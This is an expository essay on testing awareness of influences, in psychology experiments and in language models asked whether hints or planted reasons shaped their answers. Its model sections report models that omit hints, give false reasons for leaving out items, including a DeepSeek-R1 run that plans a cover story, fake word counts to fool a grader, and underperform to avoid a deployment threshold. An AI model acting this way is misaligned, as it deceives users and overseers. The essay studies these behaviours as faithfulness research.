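Psychologists have tested this by secretly giving people information about a study and then seeing whether they admitted having it. One experiment used a task like Greenspoon's, in which participants made up sentences and the experimenter was interested in their choice of pronouns. While each participant waited, an accomplice who claimed to have just finished the task said that the experimenter seemed to want sentences with "I" or "we", and that it would be better not to mention the tip.

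Very few participants admit that they were given information about a study beforehand. In 1967, Levy found that only one of 16 participants admitted it. In 1998, Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini found that only one of 81 admitted that an accomplice had given them the answer to the task. The others are unlikely to have forgotten something so recent and useful.

Golding and Lichtenstein also found low rates of admission in 1970 and tried to raise them. People were more likely to admit what they knew if the researchers told them that their answers mattered to the study's scientific integrity. That appeal can hardly have improved anyone's memory, so some of the people who did not hear it were probably withholding what they knew. The answers failed the reliability criterion because they depended on something unrelated to how people had performed the task.

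These figures don't show how many participants conceal their knowledge in an ordinary experiment. Levy's study had only 16 participants, so the true rate of admission could have been as high as 30%. The accomplice's request for secrecy also gave them a reason to stay silent that most participants don't have, and admitting that someone supplied the answer is close to admitting to cheating. A student who had only noticed many words about old age would have less to hide.

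Concealment matters most if the knowledge also changes behaviour. In *The good-subject effect*, an accomplice told 100 participants the supposed hypothesis of a study just before they took part in it. They tended to behave in ways that confirmed the hypothesis, though this depended on their attitudes towards the experiment or the experimenter. If such participants then denied knowing the hypothesis, their results would look the same as those of people who had been influenced unconsciously.

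The more people guess a study's purpose without saying so, the more they can distort its results. Suppose 20 of 100 students guess that they are supposed to walk slowly and take a second longer as a result, but only one of them says so. The researcher excludes that one, and the other 19 raise the average of the remaining 99 by about 0.2 seconds. That could produce a small false effect. But Bargh and colleagues reported a difference of almost a second, and guessing could account for that only if nearly everyone guessed and kept quiet.

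### What a model can lose between turns

A language model works from its context, the text it can currently read, which normally includes the whole conversation so far. If a researcher asks about a hint in the same conversation, the model can usually still read the hint, whereas a person may have forgotten a passing thought by the time someone asks about it.

A model may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning. Many chat systems, including those that use the standard chat formats for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, delete the chain of thought when the user sends another message and keep only the visible answer. Other systems carry the reasoning forward in some form. According to Google Cloud's documentation, developers using one thinking setting must send back "thought signatures", which are encoded records of earlier reasoning, in every multi-turn conversation.

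Suppose a model follows a professor's opinion and writes this in its reasoning but not in its answer. If the system deletes the reasoning and the user then asks why the model chose that answer, the model can see the question, the professor's opinion and its answer, but not the reasoning that led to it. It has to infer why it chose the answer, much as an outside observer would. A wrong reply would show only that the model lacked the information when it was asked to explain, not that it lacked it when it answered. Researchers who ask follow-up questions therefore need to report whether the model could still see its reasoning.

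### Hints that appear only in the reasoning

A model can still see its chain of thought while it writes the final answer in the same response, so deletion can't explain why the answer leaves out a hint that the reasoning discusses. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, re-examined the twelve models from the earlier hint experiments and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to each hint. The search covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

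| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of the cases, the answer did not mention the hint. In most of those, the model had referred to the hint in its reasoning, so the omission was plainly not due to ignorance of it. This does not show that the model knew the hint had decided its answer, because the reasoning could have mentioned the hint while considering it and setting it aside.

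Young regards the word search as conservative because it misses paraphrases. It can also produce false matches, because the search words for some hints included "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. False matches are less likely for words such as "professor", "stolen" and "leaked", and the gap between reasoning and answers also appeared with the hints that used those words.

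The models left some kinds of hints out of their final answers more often than others, which the shortness of those answers would not by itself explain. When the reasoning mentioned a hint, the final answer also mentioned it about 60% of the time if the hint was a professor's opinion, but only about a quarter of the time if it came from information the model was not supposed to have, such as a leaked answer key.

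The models were not necessarily hiding what would look bad. They were even less likely to mention a hint about a previous answer, doing so roughly one time in eight, and there is nothing shameful about agreeing with a previous answer. They may have mentioned the professor's opinion more often because it is natural to respond to an opinion that someone has offered.

Models also differ in how often they mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 answers, whereas Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in the reasoning in just 19.6% of cases. Young suggests that the gap between reasoning and answers is a by-product of training, not deliberate deception. If developers reward only the final answer, models may learn to omit anything from it that might look suspicious, but keep it in the reasoning, where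 it is useful.

### Reasons planted in a model's reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason in the model's reasoning and then asked the model to explain itself. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, choosing requests for which models nearly always list a particular item. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists of scientists.

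They then inserted a few sentences into the model's chain of thought that told it to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written them. One version gave an offensive reason, that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. The other gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The experiment used three models, with 100 runs per request and a comparison condition with nothing inserted, for a total of 45,000 runs.

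Afterwards, the researchers asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave essentially the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
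| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item after an offensive reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that disclosed the offensive reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly influenced the lists, but when asked about the missing item, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting to represent different fields. In one reply, DeepSeek-R1 argued that Einstein's main work had come too early in the century.

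DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-up replies, which is also the total number of runs with inserted text. If they asked after every run, they often asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had left out an item it had included. Counting only the cases in which the question made sense would then raise its disclosure rate after a plausible reason from 35.3% to about 63%. The correction would hardly change the contrast for Qwen3-235B, which nearly always left the item out.

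### Whether the models were reluctant

Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason about four times as often as the offensive one. This suggests that it could report an inserted reason but was unwilling to report a hateful one. But the difference would be much weaker evidence of this if the inserted text was no longer available when the model was questioned. The model would then have had to guess, and worries about sugar are a much easier guess than hatred of humans as a reason for leaving out Coca-Cola.

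Hao and colleagues do not say whether they kept the text in the conversation, and the standard formats for these models would have removed it. Some replies show that it was still there in at least some runs. In one, the model described an emotionally charged instruction in a part of its reasoning that the user couldn't see. A model without access to the text would be very unlikely to invent this, so most of the 17.9% of replies that disclosed the offensive reason presumably came from runs where the model could see the text. If the researchers handled all the runs in the same way, the model could also see it in the runs where it didn't disclose the reason.

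One DeepSeek-R1 run gives more direct evidence of withholding. Before replying, the model wrote that it remembered leaving Einstein out because it resented humanity, that it could not reveal this, and that it needed a respectable explanation, which it then planned. Its false account was therefore not due to ignorance or forgetting.

However, the set-up had encouraged this secrecy. In the conversations Hao and colleagues print, the opening instructions tell the model that its reasoning is private and the user cannot see it without permission. The inserted text adds that leaving Einstein out is the model's own decision, not the user's request. A model that continues in the voice of a character who hates humans may hide its motives because such a character would. In another example, the researchers put similar text about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message instead. DeepSeek-R1 then said openly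 that it had left Lincoln out because the user had asked it to.

It is also unclear what a fully honest reply would have been. The inserted text contained an instruction to leave the item out and a reason for leaving it out. Qwen3-235B obeyed about equally often whichever reason was given, so the instruction may have been the main cause of the omission. "I had already decided to leave Einstein out" might then have been accurate, but it would not have counted as disclosure. The question also left the model to mention the inserted reason unprompted, whereas Zhou and colleagues have models state which information they relied on.

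The contrast is therefore fairly good evidence that Qwen3-235B often knew of the offensive reason and did not give it. It is weaker evidence about why the model left the reason out. The model may have been protecting its image, playing a part, or following a trained habit of not repeating hateful text.

Hao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's internal activations while it explained itself with patterns meant to represent character traits. After offensive reasons, the highest correlations were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for "evil" and 0.41 for dishonesty, and they were almost the same after plausible reasons. Even if these patterns measure what their names suggest, the result adds little, because each figure is the strongest match among the listed items rather than a typical one, and the researchers report no comparison with honest explanations. A reply that begins by praising the user's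 question may well match the sycophancy pattern whether or not its explanation is true. The analysis also did not include Qwen3-235B, the model with the striking contrast.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

Training can make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

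OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to report honestly on its own answers. After the model answers, it receives a request for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met them, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. During training, another model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

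This removes much of the incentive to withhold, at least during training, and so helps with reliability. Confession also helps with immediacy. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the confessing model can still draw on its earlier reasoning, including internal processing that it never put into words.

A model could in principle learn to deceive the model that scores its confessions, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so it is more likely to be rewarded for faking. Claiming innocence in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can usually do better by showing exactly how it cheated, because that is easy to explain and check.

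In one experiment, a model was trained with a grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which often fooled the grader. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. As training went on, the grader became worse at detecting violations in the answers, while the model came to confess nearly all of them.

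OpenAI then ran a confession-trained version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and not confessing it. This figure appears to be a share of all runs, not of violations. If so, a model that broke instructions in 40% of runs would have left about 11% of its violations unconfessed.

Almost all the misses occurred when the model was confused, either by ambiguous instructions or because it had not realised it had made a mistake. This is what we would expect if the training had removed most of the reluctance and left mostly ignorance. But someone has to judge which misses were due to confusion, and a model that skilfully concealed a violation might look confused. The training also rewards accounts that the grader finds convincing, without checking them against an independent record of what the model did.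 The training should therefore work better for a wrong word count, which anyone can check, than for a subtle influence on the model's choice.

One of the tests suggests that a model can confess what it did and still leave out why. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After confession training, it was less likely to confess fully on this test. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these cases it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay under the limit.

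Confessions also did relatively poorly on tests that measure whether a hint or bias affected an answer. In many of these tests, a monitor that read the confession was worse at detecting the influence than one that read the chain of thought, though in some cases the confession helped. Barak and colleagues were not surprised, since the confessions concern wrongdoing and following a hint is not necessarily wrong. A model that was well aware of the hint could honestly report every rule it had broken and have no reason to mention the hint.

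## What a failed awareness test can establish

A group may score no better than guessing on an awareness test because the test gathered too little information to reveal what people knew. This can happen even when researchers have shown that a factor influenced people, asked about it promptly and in the right terms, and given nobody a reason to hide the answer. Researchers often conclude from such a score that people were unaware, but the score supports that conclusion only if the test was sensitive enough to detect awareness. Similarly, an X-ray that shows no fracture is evidence that the bone is intact only if the image is sharp enough to show one.

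The usual statistical test makes it easy to confuse failing to detect awareness with showing that there was none. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that people have no awareness, and calculates how often guessing would produce a score at least as far from chance as the one observed. Researchers call the result significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. A result that isn't significant fails to rule out guessing, but it doesn't rule out awareness either.

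### Why small studies miss awareness

If people have some awareness, and their true average score is 0.3 standard deviations above chance, a study of 20 people will usually fail to detect it. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores.) The average of 20 scores has a standard error of 1 ÷ √20, or about 0.22 standard deviations, and in a group this size the average must be about 2.09 standard errors from chance to be significant. The group therefore has to score about 0.47 standard deviations above chance, which will happen in only about a quarter of such studies. In the other three-quarters, the researcher will find no significant awareness.

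| People tested | Average needed for significance | Chance of missing a true effect of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 1% |

People with no awareness would produce a non-significant result 95% of the time. In a test of 20 people, a group with modest awareness would still produce one 75% of the time, so the result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the group is unaware (95% ÷ 75%). If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the result justifies only 56% confidence that the group was unaware. With 100 people, the same result would justify 86% confidence.

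### Finding a T among Ls

In a common experiment on unconscious learning, called contextual cuing, people search a screen full of Ls for a single T and report which way it points. Half the arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. At the end, researchers test whether people can recognise the repeated arrangements, or guess where the T would be when an L has replaced it. If the group does no better than chance, researchers usually call the learning unconscious.

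Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 analyses of such awareness tests from 73 articles. The 78.5% that were non-significant are weaker support for unconscious learning than they appear, because 21.5% were significant, and only about 5% should have been by chance if nobody had any awareness. In about two-thirds of the experiments, people scored at least slightly above chance.

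Ninety-six of the analyses had enough detail to pool. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.37. After Vadillo and colleagues removed every significant result, the rest still averaged 0.16. The median study tested 16 people, which gave it about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, almost exactly the share of tests that were significant.

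Journals' preference for significant results probably doesn't explain this pattern. If luck and selective publication were responsible, significant results should be most common in the weakest studies, but Vadillo and colleagues found that tests with more questions were more likely to detect awareness. In one earlier experiment, a test detected no significant awareness with 24 questions but did with 96.

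An effect of 0.31 could still be large enough to explain the learning, even though the gain in search speed is usually above 1 on the same scale, because researchers measure speed over hundreds of trials and awareness with a few dozen questions at most. Suppose someone has learned only two of 12 repeated arrangements and guesses on the rest. They will call about 58% of the repeated arrangements familiar and 50% of the new ones, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

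Vadillo and colleagues' analysis shows that the individual null results were poor evidence of unawareness, but their conclusion that the learning was conscious goes further than their evidence. The pooled result shows that these groups had some knowledge on average, not that everyone had it or that it made people faster. Someone who recognises an arrangement may still not know that it helped them find the T. The average of 0.31 may also be too high, because researchers often left out the details of tests that found nothing. *Unconscious or underpowered?* raises the same worry about null results in a second kind of visual learning, in which the target tends to appear in one part of the screen.

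### Picking out the people who seem unaware

When a group shows some awareness of an influence, researchers often exclude everyone who scored above chance on the awareness test and look for the influence among the rest. If it persists, these people seem to have been influenced without knowing it. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) explains why that conclusion does not follow.

Suppose that 100 people all know the same modest amount about which arrangements repeat, so that each has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question about them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On a test of ten questions, about 37 of them will get five or fewer right through bad luck alone. A researcher who labels these 37 "unaware" will find that they search the repeated arrangements just as fast as everyone else, because they know just as much. They averaged 4.4 right answers on the first test but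 would average six on a second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme score on a noisy test usually score closer to the average next time, because their luck is unlikely to repeat.

Shanks simulated 200 people who differed in how much they knew. A single quantity, *S*, which averaged 1, determined both how strongly each person was influenced and how they scored on the awareness test:

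influence (in milliseconds) = 100 × *S* + noise

awareness = 0.3 × *S* + separate noise

In the simulation, the influence averaged 101 milliseconds for the whole group and 64 milliseconds for the people who scored zero or less on awareness. A researcher with these data could have reported a large unconscious effect, although nobody had any unconscious knowledge. The error would be even greater if the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, because the "unaware" half would be just as strongly influenced as the "aware" half.

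How much this matters depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In Shanks's simulation, the awareness test's reliability is only about 8%. Reducing the noise while keeping his other values makes the false effect much smaller.

| Reliability of the awareness test | Expected influence among people who seem unaware |
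|---|---|
| 8% (as in the simulation) | 72 ms |
| 30% | 36 ms |
| 50% | 8 ms |

*The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* reports reliabilities of roughly 30% to 50% for awareness tests in large contextual-cuing experiments, but only 15% in a study of memory suppression. Regression to the mean could therefore explain most of the effect in some studies and little of it in others.

Researchers disagree about how much this problem matters. *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021), by Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin, used simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated it. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* replied to them. Sklar and Hassin were among the researchers who reported in 2012 that people could read and do arithmetic unconsciously. That team excluded most of their participants for scoring above chance on the awareness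 test, and their evidence for unconscious processing came from the rest. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin may be right that the problem is often smaller than in Shanks's example. But the influence can persist among "unaware" people even when all the knowledge is conscious, so researchers who rely on this method need to measure how reliable their own test is.

One of Shanks's examples also shows the limits of his argument. Clark and Squire taught people to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air, then asked them 17 questions about the timing of the two. When the sound overlapped with the puff, even people who did poorly on the questions learned to blink. When there was a gap between them, only people who did well on the questions learned to. Shanks points out that awareness and blinking were almost uncorrelated in the overlapping condition, so regression to the mean would be strong. But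 the correlation was about 0.7 in the gap condition, so the questionnaire was evidently not just noise. Shanks admits that regression does not explain why the correlations differed. People may have learned the overlapping version without awareness, even though selecting the low scorers could not prove it.

### Better tests and better statistics

Researchers also argue that an influence must be unconscious if people with more awareness are not influenced more. Noise undermines this argument as well, because it shrinks correlations:

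observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In the memory-suppression study, the awareness test had a reliability of 0.15 and the memory measure 0.65, so even a perfect relationship between the two would have produced a correlation of only about 0.31. The researchers found −0.09 and took this as support for an unconscious process. After a correction for noise, the confidence interval ran from −1.00 to 0.47, so the data were compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship.

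Larger samples and more reliable measures help. Pooled data from more than 1,400 people in contextual-cuing experiments gave a corrected correlation of 0.10, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.23. This is much better evidence that any relationship is weak. According to *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, about 300 people would usually be enough for strong evidence of no correlation, if the true correlation is zero and both measures have reliabilities above 0.65.

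A Bayesian test can provide evidence that people were unaware, rather than only failing to show that they were aware. Its result, the Bayes factor, compares how probable the data are under each of these two hypotheses. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence and a factor above 10 is strong. Researchers can keep testing people until the factor strongly favours one hypothesis. When Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for their 96 results, most favoured unawareness, but none strongly. Some strongly favoured awareness.

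Bayes factors depend on how much awareness the researcher expects people to have if they are aware at all. The standard setting that Vadillo and colleagues used gives half its weight to effects larger than about 0.7, more than twice the average effect they found. With this setting, slight awareness tends to count as evidence of no awareness, so a researcher who wants to rule out slight awareness needs a setting that gives more weight to small effects.

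Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, apply the same idea to individuals. They count someone as unaware only if that person's answers are evidence of unawareness, and treat everyone else as either aware or undecided. This should exclude many people who were aware but scored low by chance, but it requires many questions per person. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* reports a word-priming experiment in which the verdict on unconscious processing depended heavily on which method the researchers used to analyse the data.

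Researchers can also compare the two tasks directly, because a significant influence and a non-significant awareness score may not differ significantly from each other. Suppose that people's reaction times and their own answers both identify familiar arrangements correctly 53% of the time. If 16 people each complete 500 reaction-time trials but answer only 24 questions, 53% is far above chance for the reaction times and well within the range of guessing for the answers. A researcher who looked only at significance would conclude that people had knowledge they were unaware of, although the two measures were equally accurate.

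To compare reaction times fairly with people's own answers, researchers can turn each reaction time into a yes-or-no guess and check whether those guesses are more accurate than the answers. Several studies of briefly shown images have done this and found no difference. That may mean the influence was conscious. But reducing a reaction time to a yes or no discards information, so the method could also hide a real advantage of reaction times over answers.

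### What 32 researchers could agree on

*Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) makes ten recommendations for better methods. Each needed approval from at least two-thirds of a group of 32 researchers with differing views of consciousness, including Shanks and Vadillo.

The group asks researchers to give the awareness test enough trials to support a conclusion, and to justify the number. In 12 studies that one team reanalysed, the awareness test had 82 trials on average and the measure of influence had 335. The group also considers it essential to explain why errors in classifying people or trials as unaware could not have produced the result. It does not recommend a particular correction for these errors, because the available ones are still new. The group also says researchers should use both objective and subjective measures, and say how their conclusions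 would change if their awareness measure were biased or unreliable.

Stockart and colleagues write about things people do not consciously perceive, such as a word flashed too briefly to read. They explicitly exclude cases in which people perceive something but do not know it affected them, as when a shopper hears the accordion. Their advice about precision and misclassification still applies to the shopper, but their preferred rating scale, which runs from "no experience" to a clear image, would not help.

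In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips welcomes many of the recommendations but doubts that they will end the disagreement. People often identify images better than chance while saying they saw nothing. Some researchers attribute this to unconscious perception, and others to a faint experience that people are too cautious to report. More trials will establish the pattern more firmly without showing which explanation is right. *Zero awareness remains problematic* also argues that several of the recommendations will not resolve existing ambiguities.

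Phillips is probably right about consciousness in general. The problem is less severe if awareness means only being able to report an influence and use that knowledge, but researchers must still decide how much confidence counts as knowing.

### Who has to prove what

When the tests are weak, researchers' conclusions often depend on what they already believed. Suppose two psychologists read the same non-significant result from 20 people. One was 80% sure beforehand that the influence was unconscious, and the other was 20% sure. If the alternative is the modest awareness of 0.3, the result should move them only to 84% and 24%. The same result from 100 people would move them to 96% and 60%.

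Several commentaries on the 2014 article by Newell and Shanks debated which assumption to start from. Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, observes that researchers usually treat unawareness as the null hypothesis, which makes it hard to establish. A sceptic can always say that a test that detected no awareness was not good enough, whereas a test that detects awareness has shown that it works. For example, early studies found almost no relation between people's stated attitudes and their scores on reaction-time tests of automatic associations, so researchers inferred that people were unaware of these associations. Later studies found a clear relation after correcting for noise or asking people about their gut feelings.

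This is a strong argument against drawing conclusions from a failed test, but it does not show that the influence was conscious. Uhlmann agrees, and wants it to be as hard to conclude that an influence was conscious as to conclude that it was unconscious. One of Uhlmann's proposed standards for calling an influence conscious is that it should appear only in people who report being aware of it. That standard is too strict for a noisy test. Some people who are aware will score as unaware, as Shanks's simulation shows, so even a fully conscious influence could fail to meet it.

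Uhlmann adds that some evidence for unconscious influences does not depend on null results. People who have to give reasons for an attitude often report a different attitude afterwards, which suggests that they did not know their original reasons. Priming effects also tend to shrink or reverse when people suspect that a prime is influencing them. In their reply to the commentaries, *The primacy of conscious decision making*, Shanks and Newell (2014) answer that thinking about reasons may give people a new basis for their choice, and that they may have been aware of both the old and the new one. They also point out that going from slight to full awareness of a prime could reduce its effect. Both replies are plausible, so these findings do not settle whether the original influence was conscious or unconscious.

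Another commentary describes imaginary scientists, called Snamuhs, who reverse the usual burden of proof by treating an influence as unconscious until it is proven conscious. If a weak experiment found no link between awareness and behaviour, the Snamuhs would still believe the influence was unconscious, while human scientists would still believe it was conscious. The thought experiment shows that the choice of default needs a justification, but it gives no reason to prefer the Snamuhs' default.

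Shanks and Newell reject treating decisions as unconscious by default, because they think there is abundant evidence that conscious beliefs cause behaviour. Someone who learns that a light switch is disconnected stops pressing it. In many conditioning experiments like Lovibond's, people who do not know which signal comes before a shock do not react to that signal. This is good evidence against treating all decisions as unconscious, but it is little help in judging a particular influence such as background music, where the person would have to consciously believe that the music affected their choice. Researchers do not need a default in such a case, because they can say that they do not know.

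Sher and Winkielman give a theoretical reason to expect unconscious influences. They distinguish the processes that produce a decision from those that let people report on it. If the two are separate, some influences on a decision may never reach the reporting processes. Shanks and Newell think that people can report many mental states directly, without a second process. They accept that behaviour and report could diverge but maintain that the two are much more closely linked than many psychologists assume.

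If Sher and Winkielman are right about how the mind is organised, it is reasonable to start with a higher estimate of how often people are unaware of an influence, but a weak awareness test would be no more informative. Their argument also doesn't show which influences people miss, since a system that reports only some of its workings may report the one in question. Shanks and Newell agree with them that psychologists who want to show an unconscious influence have an incentive not to find awareness, and awareness is easier to miss with a small, noisy test. Of the 73 articles that Vadillo and colleagues reviewed, 42 mentioned the implicit nature of the learning in their titles.

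Dijksterhuis and colleagues accused Newell and Shanks of cherry-picking studies of "deliberation without attention", the idea that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after careful thought. They cited a meta-analysis that had identified the conditions under which the effect is strongest. Shanks and Newell replied that they had chosen the strongest evidence on either side, and that two other researchers had found no effect in an experiment designed to meet those conditions. That result is a good reason to doubt this effect. It does not resolve the broader complaint about selection, because a selective review cannot show how common unconscious influences are in general. However, that complaint is not evidence for any particular unconscious influence.

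Dijksterhuis and colleagues also found it "mystifying" that the review left out a 2008 brain-imaging study. In that study, people pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, and activity in two brain regions predicted their choice several seconds before they said they had made it. Shanks and Newell suggest that people may have consciously leaned towards one button before they felt they had decided. But they describe this leaning as lasting tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and the brain activity came seconds earlier. Their explanation would work only if people were aware of a leaning for much longer, and nobody had asked them whether they were.

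### Positive evidence of unawareness

The most direct evidence of unawareness would be a reliable influence together with an awareness score near zero. The score's confidence interval would have to be narrow enough to exclude any awareness that could explain the influence, and other laboratories would have to replicate the result. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* says that very few studies have achieved this.

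Researchers can avoid having to prove that awareness was zero by looking for a factor that pushes awareness and influence in opposite directions. In some experiments, a shape appears briefly and a second shape then masks it. Lengthening the gap between the two can make the first shape harder to see while increasing its effect on people's responses. This should not happen if conscious perception alone produces the effect and more of it always means a larger effect. *Measuring unconscious cognition* calls this the most powerful approach, partly because it works even when people can see the shape some of the time. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer also recommend looking for this pattern instead of selecting trials on which people say they saw nothing. But some more complicated single-process models can reproduce the pattern, and so far researchers have mostly found it with simple images.

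An unconscious influence might also have different effects from a conscious one. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, found that images people rated as invisible affected only fast responses, while images they saw affected slow responses too. If people had seen the "invisible" images but been reluctant to say so, those images should also have affected slow responses. Shanks and Newell accept similar evidence from the experiments with green squares, in which people who could not state the rule sorted the squares differently from people who could. They call this evidence impressive, though they would like researchers to repeat the experiments with questions during the task.

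A third approach is to tell people to act against the influence. Persaud and McLeod showed people a "b" or an "h" and asked them to name the letter that had not appeared. People usually succeeded when the letter stayed up for 15 milliseconds, but at 5 to 10 milliseconds they tended to name the letter they had been shown, as if it had affected them but they could not use it to follow the instruction. Other researchers have not replicated this result, so it remains uncertain.

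A similar experiment could test whether shoppers know that music affects them. Researchers could ask all shoppers to choose the wine they would have chosen in silence, and tell only half of them that accordion music makes people buy French wine. If only the uninformed shoppers still favoured French wine when the accordion played, they would seem to have lacked knowledge they could have used. If both groups favoured French wine, the result would be harder to interpret, because people can know about an influence and still fail to correct for it.

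## Asking a model whether a hint changed its answer

A researcher can ask a model directly whether a hint changed its answer, as North and colleagues asked shoppers about the music, and then check the reply by running the model again without the hint. The reply depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

### Three ways to ask

A researcher can ask the model to name what it relied on when it gives its answer. Zhou and colleagues told models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none" if they had answered from their own knowledge. The model writes this line straight after its reasoning, so the hint and the reasoning are still in its context. But the instruction doesn't single out the hint, and "depends on" is vague. A model might name a suggestion it had only considered, or write "none" because it had checked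 the suggestion and agreed with it.

An open question afterwards, such as "Why did you answer B?", does worse on both the information and sensitivity criteria. The model can truthfully cite a fact that led it to B without mentioning the hint that brought up the fact, and the question doesn't remind it of the hint. Hao and colleagues' question about the missing Einstein was also an open question of this kind.

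The researcher can also ask, "If the hint were removed, would your answer change?" This question best meets both criteria because it asks about exactly what the removal test measures and directs the model's attention to the hint.

The weakness of asking a model is that it may give the same reply whether or not the hint changed its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that the untrained Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, while a much larger Qwen model hardly ever did. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked Qwen3-8B a similar question in different words. This time it predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about half. The set-ups also differed in other ways, but neither reply can be much evidence of what the model knew.

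Researchers can make guessing harder by also asking the model which answer it would have given without the hint. When Li and colleagues did this, untrained Qwen3-8B was right only 8.9% of the time about both whether its answer would change and what it would be.

Models may also misunderstand what they are being asked to predict. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to alter the details of a case, such as a house for sale, so that their own verdict on it would change. Telling the model to imagine seeing the altered case for the first time and to predict its own response hardly improved the results. Most of the time, the model still reasoned about house prices in general and did not seem to take into account that it would be the one judging the house.

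### Why admissions need denials

A model that always says "yes, the hint changed my answer" will never miss an influence, but its replies contain no information. Nisbett and Wilson had the same difficulty with students who over-reported the influence of the word pairs. So a researcher also has to ask about hints that made no difference, and see whether the model denies their influence. Zhou and colleagues count both kinds of error:

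omission rate = influential suggestions not credited ÷ all influential suggestions

false-attribution rate = non-influential suggestions credited ÷ all non-influential suggestions

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) ÷ 2

A model that always credits the suggestion has an omission rate of 0 and a false-attribution rate of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A model that never credits it, or chooses by coin toss, also scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because suggestions usually make no difference. If only 8% of them do, a model that always writes "none" is right 92% of the time.

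The same imbalance can spoil training. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) reward a model for mentioning a factor if and only if it influenced the model's decision, so the model can't maximize its reward by mentioning every factor. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this reward on Qwen3-8B without balancing the cases where a suggestion made a difference against those where it didn't. About 79% of the suggestions made no difference, so the model could collect most of the reward by never saying that a suggestion had influenced it, and its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. They also left out other parts of the original method, so they draw no conclusion about it.

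### What eleven frontier models credited

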